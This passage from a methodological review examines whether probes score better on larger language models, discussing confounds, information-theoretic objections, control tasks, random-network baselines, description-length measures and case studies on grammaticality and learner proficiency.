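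Lugoloobi and Russell fitted a power law to the gap $1-\rho$. The exponent was 0.066 for programming, 0.045 for competition mathematics and 0.020 for grade-school mathematics, so doubling a model's size narrowed the gap by about 4%, 3% and 1% respectively. Size explained 40% of the variation in the logarithm of the gap for competition mathematics and 12% for grade-school mathematics. They conclude that probes' predictions of human-rated difficulty improve with size more clearly than their predictions of model-derived difficulty.

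Their results for individual models make this less clear. These are the correlations for two families of instruction-tuned models, which have had further training to follow instructions:

| Model | Competition mathematics (human ratings) | Programming (human ratings) | Grade-school mathematics (model-derived ratings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3B | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
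| Llama 8B | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Llama 70B | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.53 |

In the Llama models, all three scores rise with size, including the one for model-derived ratings. In Qwen2.5, the score for competition mathematics is flat from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, even though people supplied the ratings for it. The score for grade-school mathematics doesn't rise either. Each mathematics dataset has only 500 problems, so many of the smaller differences could be sampling error.

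The comparison also cannot separate the effect of the ratings' source from the effect of the problems themselves, because no set of problems had both human and model-derived ratings. Grade-school problems may vary less in difficulty, which would make them harder to rank.

The small gains could also come from how Lugoloobi and Russell selected the scores. They tried every layer and several token positions in each model, then reported the best score on the same data they had used to choose it. Larger models usually have more layers (80 in the largest Qwen2.5 model and 28 in the 1.5-billion-parameter one), so they had more chances of a high score by luck.

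Probes for whether an answer is correct give the most irregular results. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained such probes on 11 models in *The Confidence Manifold*, using TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The AUROC was 0.80 to 0.84 for three sizes of GPT-2, which dates from 2019, and 0.91 to 0.97 for the eight newer models. Among the newer models, size made little consistent difference. Probes scored 0.93 on the Llama model with 1 billion parameters, 0.97 on the 3-billion model and 0.92 on the 8-billion model. They scored 0.95 on Qwen2.5-14B, the largest model in the study.

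### What else changes with size

The largest GPT-2 model in that study has 774 million parameters, not far below the smallest Llama model, but its probe error was more than twice as large (0.16 against 0.07). If all 11 models were plotted together, much of the rise in scores with size would therefore come from the difference between old and new model families.

Wu and Wei found large differences between model families of the same size. At 8 billion parameters, their fitted lines for truth judgement give an error of about 0.057 for Qwen3.5 and 0.106 for OLMo-3. They measured about the same error for Qwen2.5 at 72 billion parameters as the line gives for Qwen3.5 at 8 billion, so on this task the change from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3.5 reduced error about as much as a roughly ninefold increase in size. Families differ in training text, amount of training and design details, and these comparisons can't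 separate their effects.

The same problem affects tests of what models write or predict. *Towards Fundamental Language Models* (Collado-Montañez, Ureña-López and Montejo-Ráez, 2025) tested 23 models on standard benchmarks, without probes. Size explained 81% of the variation in how well the models recalled facts, but only about half of that in their command of language. Qwen2.5-0.5B scored slightly higher on language than Gemma-2-9B, a model almost 20 times its size.

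Probe accuracy also depends on the amount of training, even when model size and family stay the same. Wu and Wei tested OLMo-3 at several points in training, using their simpler, last-token probe. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the error on truth judgement was 0.286 after 10,000 training steps, 0.151 at the end of the first stage of training and 0.111 in the released model. In the 32-billion-parameter model, it was 0.177 after 15,000 steps and 0.072 on release. The error was therefore higher for the larger model early in training than for the released smaller one. The law for size does not include the amount of training, and Wu and Wei leave a law that combines the two to future work.

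Further training as an assistant also changes the score. It reduced the Qwen2.5 models' error on truth judgement by 13% to 40%, depending on size. Lugoloobi and Russell found a more extreme case on programming difficulty, where the base version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.65 and the instruction-tuned 1-billion-parameter model scored 0.68. This may be partly because they formatted the problems as chat messages, which base models have had less training on. Their overall trend includes both base and tuned models, so it doesn't separate the effect of tuning from that of size.

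Even within a model family, parameter count rises together with width and depth. Wu and Wei compared three pairs of models with the same number of layers but different sizes. The larger model in each pair had a lower error, by about as much as the law predicts, so the improvement does not depend on added layers. They could not separate parameter count from width in this way. Across all six tasks, parameter count and width predicted a left-out model's error about equally well, though width did somewhat better on truth judgement.

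"Size" is ambiguous for mixture-of-experts models because they use only some of their parameters for each token. One Qwen3.5 model has 35 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion per token. Its error was 0.044, while the law for ordinary Qwen3.5 models gives 0.028 for 35 billion parameters and 0.089 for 3 billion.

Few studies hold all of this fixed. Huang and colleagues did so by training their own models. Among the studies of public models, Gurnee and Tegmark made one of the cleaner comparisons, because Meta trained all three Llama-2 models on 2 trillion tokens. They also probed EleutherAI's Pythia models and found much lower scores, which they suspected was because those models had been trained on only 300 billion tokens. Wu and Wei fitted a separate line to each family, which removes differences between developers but may leave differences in training between sizes. Li and Kim combine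 several families in their main trends, as do Lugoloobi and Russell.

Pythia is useful for studying size because EleutherAI trained every model in the series on the same text in the same order. Gurnee and Tegmark found that probes for place and time scored better on larger Pythia models. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) found a different pattern when it tested whether probes could recover a pairing stated earlier in the prompt. Accuracy was close to chance in the models with 160 and 410 million parameters, and between 0.65 and 0.71 in those with 1 billion or more, with little difference between these larger sizes.

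## Whether a better probe score means that more is represented

The argument's second premise is that probes score better on larger models because those models encode more. There are at least two other explanations. A larger model may contain the same information in a form that is easier to read. Its wider activations may also give the probe more weights, so the probe learns more of the task by itself. Researchers have developed several ways to tell these explanations apart, mostly by studying grammatical properties in small models, but the same methods apply to comparisons between model sizes.

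### The information-theoretic objection

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, define what a probe should measure as the mutual information between a property $T$ and an activation $R$:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R).$$

Here $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the property without the activation, in bits, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the activation is known. Nobody can calculate $H(T \mid R)$ exactly, but a probe's expected loss on new data is never below it, so subtracting that loss from $H(T)$ gives a lower bound on the information. For parts of speech in English, $H(T)$ was 3.61 bits, and the best probe of a multilingual version of BERT, Google's 2018 language model, had an average loss of 0.23 bits. BERT's activations therefore contain at least about 3.38 bits of information about a word's part of speech.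 A more accurate probe gives a tighter bound, so Pimentel and colleagues recommend using the best probe available, however complex it is.

Their recommendation has an awkward consequence. Let $S$ be a sentence and $f(S)$ the activations that a model computes from it. The data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, says that processing cannot add information:

$$I(T; f(S)) \le I(T; S).$$

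If the model never gives two different sentences the same activations, someone could in principle work back from the activations to the sentence. The inequality then also holds in the other direction, so the activations contain exactly as much information about the property as the text does. The assumption is mild, because two sentences are very unlikely to produce identical lists of real numbers, although the proof ignores the limited precision of computer arithmetic.

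If this is right, a model with 0.5 billion parameters contains as much information about whether a sentence is grammatical as one with 72 billion. A network with random weights contains the same amount, as long as it represents different sentences differently. A perfect probe would score equally well on all three, so we could learn something about language from its score, but nothing about what any of the models had learned.

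The experiments in the same paper show that real probes are far from perfect. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT's activations with fastText, an older method that gives each word the same list of numbers in every context. They tested 11 languages and used the best of 50 probes for each estimate. For parts of speech, BERT gave a higher estimate than fastText in only five languages, and by less than 9%. For the grammatical relation between two words, which depends more on context, BERT's advantage was at most about 12%.

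In Turkish, the estimated information about parts of speech was 4.2% lower for BERT than for fastText. BERT's activations cannot actually contain less of this information, because anyone who can identify the word from BERT's activation can look up its fastText entry. The probe had not learned to use BERT's activations as well from the available data. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers need a rigorous definition of ease of extraction, though the paper does not attempt to give one.

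### Information that a particular probe can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, had proposed one a few weeks earlier. They start from a set of permitted predictors $\mathcal V$, such as all linear probes, and ask how much the best of them gains from seeing the activation:

$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{g \in \mathcal V} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log g[X](Y)\big], \qquad I_{\mathcal V}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X).$$

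The quantity $H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X)$ is the lowest average loss that any permitted predictor can achieve when given $X$, and $H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid \varnothing)$ is the lowest average loss without $X$. The second minus the first is called $\mathcal V$-information. Suppose that half of a set of sentences are grammatical, so that guessing gives an average loss of 1 bit per sentence. If the best linear probe has a loss of 0.4 bits on a small model and 0.2 bits on a large one, linear probes can use 0.6 bits per sentence from the small model and 0.8 from the large one.

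When $\mathcal V$ contains every possible predictor, $\mathcal V$-information is ordinary mutual information, and the objection applies in full. When $\mathcal V$ is restricted, processing can increase $\mathcal V$-information. In an example from Xu and colleagues, an encrypted message and its decrypted version contain the same information in the ordinary sense, but a reader with limited computing power can use only the decrypted one. *Data Checklist* (2024), which applies the measure to datasets, makes the general point that computing a feature adds no information but can make existing information more usable.

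The reply is especially convincing for factual truth. Only a reader who already knows Darnell's career can tell whether "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army", a sentence from Wu and Wei's dataset, is true. An unlimited probe could learn such facts from its labels without a language model, but a linear probe with a few thousand labels cannot. If the linear probe judges new statements correctly, most of the information it uses probably comes from the model.

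Some probe studies already measure usable information. For linear regression, Xu and colleagues show that $\mathcal V$-information is $R^2$ multiplied by the variance of the target. Gurnee and Tegmark's scores for latitude and longitude are therefore estimates of the information that linear probes can use.

The second premise then holds in a weaker form. A larger model can encode more of a property for linear probes without encoding more for every kind of probe. For instance, a linear probe does far worse than a slightly more flexible one on the two rare features that share one number. Size also creates a problem of its own. Linear probes of 4,096 numbers are a much richer set of predictors than linear probes of 64 numbers, so keeping the type of probe the same does not keep its capacity the same.

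### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured a probe's capacity directly. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it for every occurrence, so that "cat" might always count as an adverb. The language model they probed, ELMo, could not have learned these tags. A probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on this control task:

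| Probe of ELMo's first layer | Real parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the largest could have achieved much of its score by memorising words. Alain and Bengio had compared probes to thermometers, but Hewitt and Liang prefer to compare them to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials.

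Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their ranking. Linear probes for part of speech were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which is closer to the input, and that probes use it to make their predictions. Similarly, if word identity is easier to read from a larger model than from a smaller one, the larger model's probe may score better on parts of speech even though the model represents no more grammar.

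Pimentel and colleagues object to penalising a probe for memorising words, because memorising words is part of knowing a language. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompting-based probe scored 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective probe in the study, although other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that random tags isolate the probe's own contribution. If the probe learned the tags without help from the representation, it should learn them equally well from any representation.

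Hewitt and Liang's own figures support this criticism. Linear probes' accuracy on random tags (their accuracy on the real task minus their selectivity) was 71.2% on the first layer, 65.2% on the second and 75.7% on an untrained network. This control accuracy therefore depends on the model as well as the probe. Barez and colleagues take low selectivity to mean only that researchers can't tell whether the probe relied on spurious features. A difference in selectivity between two models also needs careful interpretation, since accuracy on the real task and control accuracy can both change with the model.

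A control task is most useful when it targets a shortcut that the probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would work when transplanted. Activations early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffled the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in the main results beat this control, by an average AUROC margin of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen2.5 7B.

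### Wide activations and small datasets

A linear probe has one weight for each entry of the activation, so wider models give it more freedom. A counting theorem by the information theorist Thomas Cover shows how much this matters. Take $n$ points in $d$ dimensions, with no accidental alignments among them, and label each point "yes" or "no" by tossing a coin. The chance that some linear probe can fit all the labels perfectly is

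$$P(n,d) = 2^{-(n-1)} \sum_{k=0}^{d} \binom{n-1}{k},$$

which is also the chance of getting at most $d$ heads in $n-1$ tosses. For 1,000 points, it is about $10^{-199}$ in 64 dimensions and $10^{-90}$ in 192, so a perfect fit practically never happens. In 499 dimensions it is exactly one half. In 999 or more, and therefore in 1,024, it is 1, so a linear probe can fit every possible labeling. Almost the entire change happens between 450 and 550 dimensions.

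A probe trained on 1,000 examples is guaranteed perfect accuracy on those examples if the model has a width of 1,024, so that accuracy is not evidence about the model. There is no such guarantee for a model with a width of 64. On Qwen2.5-7B, which has a width of 3,584, a probe can perfectly fit any labeling of up to 3,585 examples.

Regression has the same problem. If someone fits $n$ random values with $p$ unrelated inputs and a constant, the expected $R^2$ on the same data is

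$$\mathbb{E}[R^2] = \frac{p}{n-1}.$$

The chance level for Huang and colleagues' regression, with 50 components and 100 tokens, is 50/99, or about 0.51, at every model size. If they had used whole activations, it would have been 0.65 in their smallest model, which has a width of 64, and 1 in any model with a width of 99 or more. They would then have found a strong trend with size even if no model had learned the order.

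Testing on new examples removes the problem when there is only noise to learn. A probe that fits 1,000 coin tosses perfectly will still get only about half of the next 1,000 right, no matter how wide the activation is. The regression on random values would typically score below zero on new tokens.

But held-out testing does not rule out memorisation if the probe can memorise something that the training and test examples share. Hewitt and Liang tested their probes on sentences left out of training, and the probes still predicted 71% to 93% of the random tags, because most of the words had also occurred in the training sentences. The highest possible score on such a task is roughly the share of test words that also occur in training. A wider activation may let a linear probe memorise more words, so its held-out score could rise with model size even on a task that no model has learned.

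To prevent a probe from raising its score by memorising which answers are usually correct, researchers can keep each group of related examples together when they split the data into training and test sets. Wu and Wei divided their statements about facts by relation. If statements about where people were born are in the test set, none are in the training set, so the probe gains nothing by memorising common birthplaces.

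Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) did the same with words in *Character Information in Language Models*, which probed 16 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters for properties such as a word's last letter. No word appeared in both the training and test data. They also subtracted the accuracy of simple predictors from that of the probes. These predictors were given only facts about the word, such as its length or set of letters.

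With these precautions, probe scores on the word's own tokens did not reliably rise with model size. Their correlation with the logarithm of model size was 0.47 for the last letter (p = 0.066), −0.05 for the most frequent letter and −0.16 for the first. But when the prompt asked for the letter and the probe read the position where the answer should come next, the correlation was 0.73 for the last letter and 0.72 for the most frequent one.

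In the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, the word's last letter was harder for probes to read at the answer position (26 points above the simple predictors) than at the word itself (31 points). In Microsoft's Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, it was easier to read at the answer position (43 points, against 34 at the word). Acharya and colleagues say they cannot tell why from their measurements. The larger models may compute more about the word, combine information from several of its tokens, or put the information in a format that linear probes read more easily. Even a careful comparison of probe scores can therefore fail to show whether a model represents more information or only makes it easier to read.

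### Networks with random weights

Fitting a probe to shuffled labels shows what score to expect by chance, but not how much of the score comes from information already in the input. To measure that, researchers keep the real labels and randomise the network's weights, since a probe can often recover information about the input even from an untrained network.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for this test. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people. Standard analyses found areas of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for their thousands of comparisons. The paper argues that interpretability methods produce similar false discoveries, and it cites reports that probes, sparse autoencoders and intervention methods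 have produced plausible findings on random networks.

It proposes a simple test. Fit the same probe to the trained network and to $B$ copies of the network with fresh random weights, then calculate

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{random copies that score at least as well}\}}{B+1}.$$

A small value means that random networks rarely match the trained one. With 100 copies, the smallest possible value is about 0.01. The paper applied the test to three probing tasks:

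| Task and model | Result |
|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive (BERT) | Every layer beat guessing, but none was significantly better than the random copies |
| Parts of speech (BERT) | Only the middle layers were significantly better |
| Coordinates of places (Pythia, 160 million parameters) | $R^2$ was about 0.45 from the input embeddings alone and 0.38 after random layers; the last trained layers were significantly better than random ones |

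These results show that beating a guess is a very low standard. They don't show that BERT represents nothing about sentiment, because the probes had only 1,000 sentences and the trained network's advantage grew in later layers. For places, the random copies kept Pythia's trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token before any layer processes it. Much of the geography in this small model was already in those embeddings, so a probe of a later layer should get credit only for what the layers add.

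The random baseline can also change with size. A wider random network turns the same text into more numbers, which gives a linear probe more combinations of the input to choose from. Comparing sizes therefore requires random copies of every model. If the random score rises with width almost as fast as the trained score, the improvement is weak evidence about what larger models learn.

### Choosing the best layer

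Reporting the best score from any layer, as Lugoloobi and Russell did, gives deeper models more chances of a lucky result. In the extreme case where no layer contains any information about a yes-or-no property, each layer's accuracy on 400 test examples would vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. If the layers' scores were independent, the best of 28 layers would score about 55.0% on average and the best of 80 about 56.1%.

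The bias gives the deeper model an extra advantage of only about one point. In practice the advantage should be even smaller, because neighbouring layers share most of their content and so their results are not independent.

Acharya and colleagues measured the bias by choosing the layer on one part of the data and scoring it on another. Choosing and scoring it on the same data would have inflated accuracy by 0.1 to 1.9 points, depending on the task, and the inflation did not increase with model depth. They tried 12 evenly spaced layers in every model, regardless of depth. Wu and Wei similarly tried their single-layer probe at the same five relative depths in most models.

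Always probing the final layer is probably worse, even though it avoids having to choose a layer, because it penalised small models much more in Wu and Wei's tests.

### Measuring the effort of learning

$\mathcal V$-information is defined by the best probe of a given type, the one we would find with unlimited labels. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, also account for the effort needed to find that probe. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have a model's activations but only Alice has the labels, and ask how many bits she must send for Bob to reconstruct them. She can send fewer bits if the activations make the labels easy to predict.

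In the version that is easier to apply, called the online code, Alice sends the labels in blocks. Bob has nothing to learn from at first, so the first block costs the full price of $\log_2 K$ bits per label, where $K$ is the number of classes. Both of them then train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use its predictions to compress the next block, which costs fewer bits the better the predictions are. The total is

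$$L = n_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{j=2}^{S}\;\sum_{i \in \mathcal{B}_j} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_{j-1}(y_i \mid x_i)},$$

where $n_1$ is the number of labels in the first block, $S$ is the number of blocks, $\mathcal{B}_j$ is the set of examples in block $j$ and $q_{j-1}$ is the probe trained on all the blocks before it.

For example, suppose Alice sends 800 yes-or-no labels in blocks of 100, 100, 200 and 400. The first block takes 100 bits. With activations from one model, the successive probes have losses of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 bits per label, so the other blocks take 50, 60 and 80 bits, for a total of 290. With activations from a second model, the losses are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, and the total is 390. The final probes have the same loss, but the lower total means that the property is easier to learn from the first model's activations.

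The other version, the variational code, charges for the probe itself:

$$L = \mathrm{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha) - \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\beta} \sum_i \log_2 p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i).$$

Alice and Bob agree in advance on $\alpha$, a distribution over probe weights, and training produces a second distribution, $\beta$. The first term measures how far $\beta$ is from $\alpha$, which gives the length of the code needed to describe the probe. The second term is the length of the code needed to describe the labels given the probe.

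Voita and Titov tested both codes on Hewitt and Liang's tasks. On ELMo's first layer, a probe scored 97.5% on real parts of speech and 91.9% on random tags, but the online code needed 96 kilobits for the real ones and 515 for the random ones. On the input embeddings, accuracy was higher for random tags (96.3% against 93.7%), but their code was much longer (302 kilobits against 173). Across ten probe designs, accuracy on the embeddings was higher for the random tags in eight cases, but their code was never shorter.

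Code length also separates trained from random networks more clearly than accuracy does. In a larger dataset of parts of speech, a probe scored 97.8% on ELMo's first layer and 95.7% when random weights replaced everything above the embeddings. The online code was 192 kilobits for the trained network and 294 kilobits for the random one. It was 462 kilobits for the embeddings alone, so even random layers helped, by mixing in information about neighbouring words.

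The measure still depends on a probe, since Alice and Bob must agree on one. But it gives a model a better score when a probe can learn the property from few examples, which a single accuracy figure does not reflect.

### How much of the gap depends on the number of labels

Wu and Wei provide the data to see how much this matters across model sizes, because they trained each probe on ten different numbers of labels. For the probe that reads every layer, they summarise the results on truth judgement with a second law, which adds the number of labels $D$ to the law for size:

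$$E(N,D) = E(N) + \big(0.5 - E(N)\big)\,\frac{B}{B + D\sqrt{N}}.$$

Here $E(N)$ is the error that the size law predicts with ample labels, and 0.5 is the error of a guess. The fraction is the part of the distance between them that the probe has yet to cover. It is 1 with no labels and falls to one half at $D = B/\sqrt N$. For Qwen2.5 models, $B$ is about 3,400. The law gives these errors for the smallest and largest models:

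| Labels | 0.5 billion parameters | 72 billion parameters | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| 10,000 | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| 100,000 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.11 |

With 32 labels, both probes are close to guessing and the models look almost the same. With 1,000, the larger model looks much better. With a million, the gap has fallen to 0.11, close to the 0.12 that Wu and Wei measured. More than half of the gap at 1,000 labels therefore exists because the smaller model's probe needs more labels. A study with 1,000 labels would overstate how much more the larger model represents.

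The law is approximate, with an average error of 0.03 and a maximum of 0.115 across the 70 measurements it is based on. When Wu and Wei fitted each model separately, the probe covered half the distance after 8,200 labels in the smallest model and 240 in the largest, a much larger difference than the shared constant allows. With those figures, the gap at 1,000 labels would be about 0.32, and even more of it would close with more labels.

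The measured curves show the same contrast. To reach an error of 0.20 on truth judgement, a probe needed about 310,000 labels on the smallest model and 480 on the largest. To reach an error of 0.15 on harmful requests, it needed 3,200 and 36. Which type of probe works better also depends on the number of labels. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the simpler last-token probe judged truth better with fewer than about 9,100 labels, and the probe that reads every layer did better with more.

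The remaining gap of 0.11 is a difference in what one type of linear probe can use, even with a million labels, not the true difference in content. A more flexible probe might narrow the gap, and by the information-theoretic argument an unlimited one would close it. How much a model represents can only be measured relative to a specified reader, such as a particular type of probe.

### What a fair comparison should report

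A study that uses probe scores to claim that larger models represent more of a property should therefore report:

- scores at several numbers of labels, or a description length, so that readers can see whether the gap closes as labels are added;
- the type of probe and its number of weights at each size, ideally with a second comparison in which every model's activations are reduced to the same number of dimensions;
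- the score of the same probe on random copies of each model, and on a control task that targets the most likely shortcut;
- how the data was split, and whether any word, name or template appears in both parts;
- how many layers the researchers tried in each model, and whether they chose the best one on separate data.

Acharya and colleagues took many of these precautions, although they did not run a control task with random labels. Their results show the value of the precautions, which left a clear trend with model size at the answer position but none at the word itself.

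If a gap remains after these checks, the second premise is reasonable in a limited form, namely that a specified type of probe can extract more of the property from the larger model. This is still worth knowing because the later layers of a network can do only limited computation, so information that is easy for a probe to extract may also be easier for the model to use.

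## Which property the probe has found

The argument's third premise is that the direction a probe finds represents the labeled property, not another property correlated with it. Fitting a probe finds whatever separates two sets of examples. If every false statement in a dataset were longer than the true ones, a probe that detected length would score as well as one that detected truth. Comparing the probe with one fitted to a random network, or testing it on held-out data, might not reveal the mistake, because a trained model may well represent length and the held-out examples would have the same correlation. To learn which property a probe detects, researchers need examples in which the two properties are not correlated.

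### Separating properties that go together

The most direct way to check which property a probe has found is to build pairs of examples that differ in almost nothing except that property. Wu and Wei's pairs of true and false statements go further, because each false answer is the true answer for someone else. "United States Army" is right for some people and wrong for others, so a probe cannot predict the label from the phrase alone.

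Even carefully written pairs can contain cues to the label. On Wu and Wei's statements about people's given names, a classifier given only the text reached an AUROC of 0.85, probably because the right answer often resembles part of the full name, as "Gen'ichi" does for Genichi Kawakami. Claude wrote their pairs of harmful and harmless requests while a program tracked words that appeared more often on one side. Even so, pairs with "never" only in the harmful request outnumbered pairs with it only in the harmless one by 13,896. Later edits reduced the difference to 7,377, out of about 523,000 pairs.

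A text-only baseline measures how well a dataset's labels can be predicted without a model's activations. On 14 public safety datasets, a classifier whose only input was which words each text contained reached AUROCs between 0.70 and 1.00. Activations also carry information about words, so a high probe score on these datasets is weak evidence that a model represents harm.

Researchers can also fit a probe to one kind of data and test it on another, such as a new topic, language or collection of texts. A shortcut that worked in the training data will often fail there. But this test can't expose a correlation that holds in both kinds of data. Ungrammatical sentences tend to be improbable in every language, so a probe that detected improbability rather than ungrammaticality might still work when trained on English and tested on Russian. To rule out a property like that, researchers have to measure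 it and control for it.

### Grammaticality

Li and Kim used all of these methods except a text-only baseline, and their probe passed most of the tests. They first removed the effect of the word at which they read the activation by subtracting the average activation for that word. They also fitted probes just before the word that makes a sentence ungrammatical. At that point the two sentences in a pair may already differ in wording, but neither has broken a rule. These probes found no signal in any of the 25 models.

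The direction also transferred between kinds of grammatical error. When Li and Kim fitted probes to one dataset at a time, leaving out tests on the same kind of error lowered the share of probes that succeeded at the end of the sentence by only 2.2 percentage points on average. Accuracy was still 6.6 points higher when probes were tested on the kind of error they were fitted to, so part of what they learned was specific to that kind.

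Li and Kim separated grammaticality from probability by reversing the usual correlation between them in the training data. They drew the ungrammatical training sentences from the most probable fifth of the available sentences, and the grammatical ones from the least probable fifth. A probe that relied on probability would learn to call improbable sentences grammatical, and should then do badly on ordinary test data. Average accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points in any model, and in some models it rose. Most probes that had succeeded before still succeeded, except in the smallest models.

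This test controls for the probability of the whole sentence, but a sentence made of common words can be probable overall and still contain one word that is unexpected in its context. A probe might detect that unexpected word. Another of Li and Kim's experiments makes this explanation less likely. They fitted probes to plausible sentences and tested them on sentences in which every verb had an unsuitable subject or object, so both sentences in each test pair were odd but only one was ungrammatical. Accuracy averaged only 1.1 points lower than on plausible sentences, and 90% of the probes that had worked on plausible sentences also worked on the implausible ones.

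Linguists also distinguish grammaticality from acceptability, which is how natural a sentence seems to a reader and depends on meaning as well as grammar. Li and Kim took 26 datasets that contrast sentences in other ways, including plausibility, truth and how easily a reader can picture the scene. Probes fitted to grammar succeeded in 11.2% of tests on these datasets, and probes fitted to these datasets succeeded in 11.5% of tests on grammar. The corresponding figure for probes fitted and tested on grammar was 55.9%. There is some overlap, then, and Li and Kim removed it by subtraction. If $\theta$ is the grammar direction and $\phi$ is a direction for one of the other contrasts, the part of $\theta$ at right angles to $\phi$ is

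$$\theta_\phi = \theta - \frac{\theta\cdot\phi}{\lVert\phi\rVert^2}\,\phi .$$

For example, if $\theta = (2,1)$ and $\phi = (1,0)$, the remainder is $(0,1)$. In Li and Kim's experiment, the remaining direction distinguished grammatical from ungrammatical sentences almost as well as the original. When they instead subtracted the average of 26 other grammar directions, the probe no longer distinguished the sentences, so the method can remove a shared signal when there is one. They conclude that the probe detects a mixture of grammaticality and acceptability, mostly grammaticality.

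Finally, they fitted probes to English in the five models with the strongest signals and tested those probes on German, French, Russian, Hebrew and Mandarin Chinese. In the Llama models, the English probes succeeded almost as often as probes fitted to each test language. In OLMo-7B and Qwen3-4B, they succeeded far less often. So a direction for grammaticality can work across languages in one model and be largely specific to English in another.

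This is good evidence for the third premise in larger models. The evidence is weaker in the smallest models because reversing the correlation with probability and subtracting the other directions did the most damage there. Probes in small and medium-sized models also depended more on the kind of error. The trend with size that Li and Kim found may therefore reflect a signal that becomes both stronger and more specific to grammaticality.

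### Language proficiency

Probes for how well someone writes in a foreign language did much worse on new data. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, probed seven embedding models (0.3 to 8 billion parameters), which turn a text into a single list of numbers. They used 6,049 essays by language learners, from nine collections in seven languages. Each essay had a level on the Common European Framework of Reference, which runs from A1 for beginners to C2. They merged the top two levels, C1 and C2, because almost all the C2 essays came from just two collections.

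They scored the probes with quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises a prediction by the square of its distance from the right level:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}.$$

Here $O_{ij}$ is the number of essays at level $i$ that the probe placed at level $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is the number expected there by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. The text-only baseline was a classifier trained on each essay's length, average sentence length and average word length.

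When the test essays came from the same nine collections as the training essays, the probes averaged 0.587 and the baseline scored 0.446. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan then held out one whole collection at a time. The probes' average fell to 0.379 and the baseline's score to 0.336, so the probes' advantage shrank from 0.141 to 0.043.

Three of the models belong to the Qwen3 family and differ mainly in size. The table gives their scores, averaged over five types of probe:

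| Model | Familiar collections, best layer | Familiar collections, all layers | New collection, best layer | New collection, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.684 | 0.626 | 0.427 | 0.384 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.705 | 0.661 | 0.452 | 0.372 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.712 | 0.643 | 0.453 | 0.352 |

The best-layer score rises with model size on familiar collections. On new collections it rises slightly, and the average over all layers falls. Most of that fall comes from linear regression probes, which did badly on the larger models. Without them, all three averages are about 0.38. The highest score on new collections, 0.520, came from a model with 0.6 billion parameters from a different family. A study that tested only on familiar collections would have reported that larger models represent proficiency better, but the scores on new collections show little sign of that.

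The probes may have learned to recognise an essay's language or topic, since either allows a good guess at its level in these collections. Only 2 of the 806 Italian essays are above level B1, and only 1 of the 488 essays in one of the English collections is below it. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan contrast their results with those of Chi and colleagues (2026), whose probes for essay scores reached about 0.67 on essay topics left out of training. Those essays were all written by American students, so the probes might still fail on a new group of writers.

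Part of the drop probably comes from differences between the collections rather than from the models. One collection assigns proficiency levels by the course a student attended, and another by having 37 judges compare essays in pairs. A probe that had learned one definition of proficiency perfectly would still score lower under another. Kappa can also fall when a collection has a narrow range of levels, even if the probe's errors stay the same size. Both effects may have contributed to the baseline's decline from 0.446 to 0.336.

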